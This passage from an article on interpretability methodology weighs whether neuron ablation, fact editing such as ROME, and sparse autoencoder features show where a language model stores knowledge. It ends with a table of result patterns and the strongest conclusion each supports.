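Another comparison weakens the claim that the capability is located in those neurons. The researchers set the located neurons in Llama2-7B to zero and trained all the others. After ten passes through the data, this model scored 25.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 25.8% from training only the located neurons. With a looser threshold, which selects more neurons, training the located neurons gave 26.3%, and training an equal number of random neurons gave 23.8%. Training the located neurons is an efficient way to improve the capability, but the model can also learn it using other neurons.

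### Editing a fact as a test of storage

If a fact is stored in certain weights, changing those weights should change the fact, and changing others should not. ROME, a method for rewriting facts, edits the fifth layer of GPT-J, and researchers have taken its success as evidence that facts are stored there. But when Huang and colleagues applied the same edit to other layers, it worked about as well. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which suggests that the place where a search locates knowledge may not be the place that most influences its expression.

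There are at least two explanations. The model may store the fact in many layers, or the edit may add a new instruction that overrides the old fact without erasing it. In the second case, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored, even if the edit targeted the located layer. Editing would be better evidence of where a fact is stored if it worked in the located weights, failed in equally large sets of weights elsewhere, and also changed the answers to questions that follow from the fact.

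Even then, the edited weights might hold word patterns rather than knowledge, since Niu and colleagues (2024) changed grammatical behaviour with the same editing methods.

The neuron may also be the wrong unit in which to look for stored knowledge, as Zou, Jiao and Hu argued in their 2026 study of culture. They instead use features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Knowledge of Iranian breakfasts and detection of the word "Iran" could share a neuron but have separate features.

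*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this technique to languages and reports that removing the features tied to one language significantly reduces ability only in that language. If this holds for both French and Chinese, for example, the result is a double dissociation, which the culture-general neurons lack.

The other objections still apply to features. A feature, like a neuron, can route a question to knowledge stored elsewhere, and a test that removes one still needs a random baseline, closely related controls and varied wordings.

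### The strongest conclusion from each pattern

The conclusions below assume that the researchers used new questions for the final test and compared the chosen units with random ones.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The target score falls, with no control | The model needs these units for something the target benchmark requires |
| The target and control scores fall about equally | The units have wider uses, and may include some that serve the target alone |
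| The target score falls and the controls stay within a fixed margin | The model needs the units more for the target than for those controls, perhaps because the controls are easier |
| A second set of units shows the reverse pattern on the same two tasks | The two tasks don't depend on one shared resource in the same way, though they may still use all the same parts |
| The target score falls for every wording and format, and neighbouring knowledge survives | The model needs the units for this knowledge and not just for certain prompts, but they may only provide access to it |
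| In addition, editing these units changes the fact and everything that follows from it, and equal edits elsewhere fail | The units probably store at least part of the knowledge |
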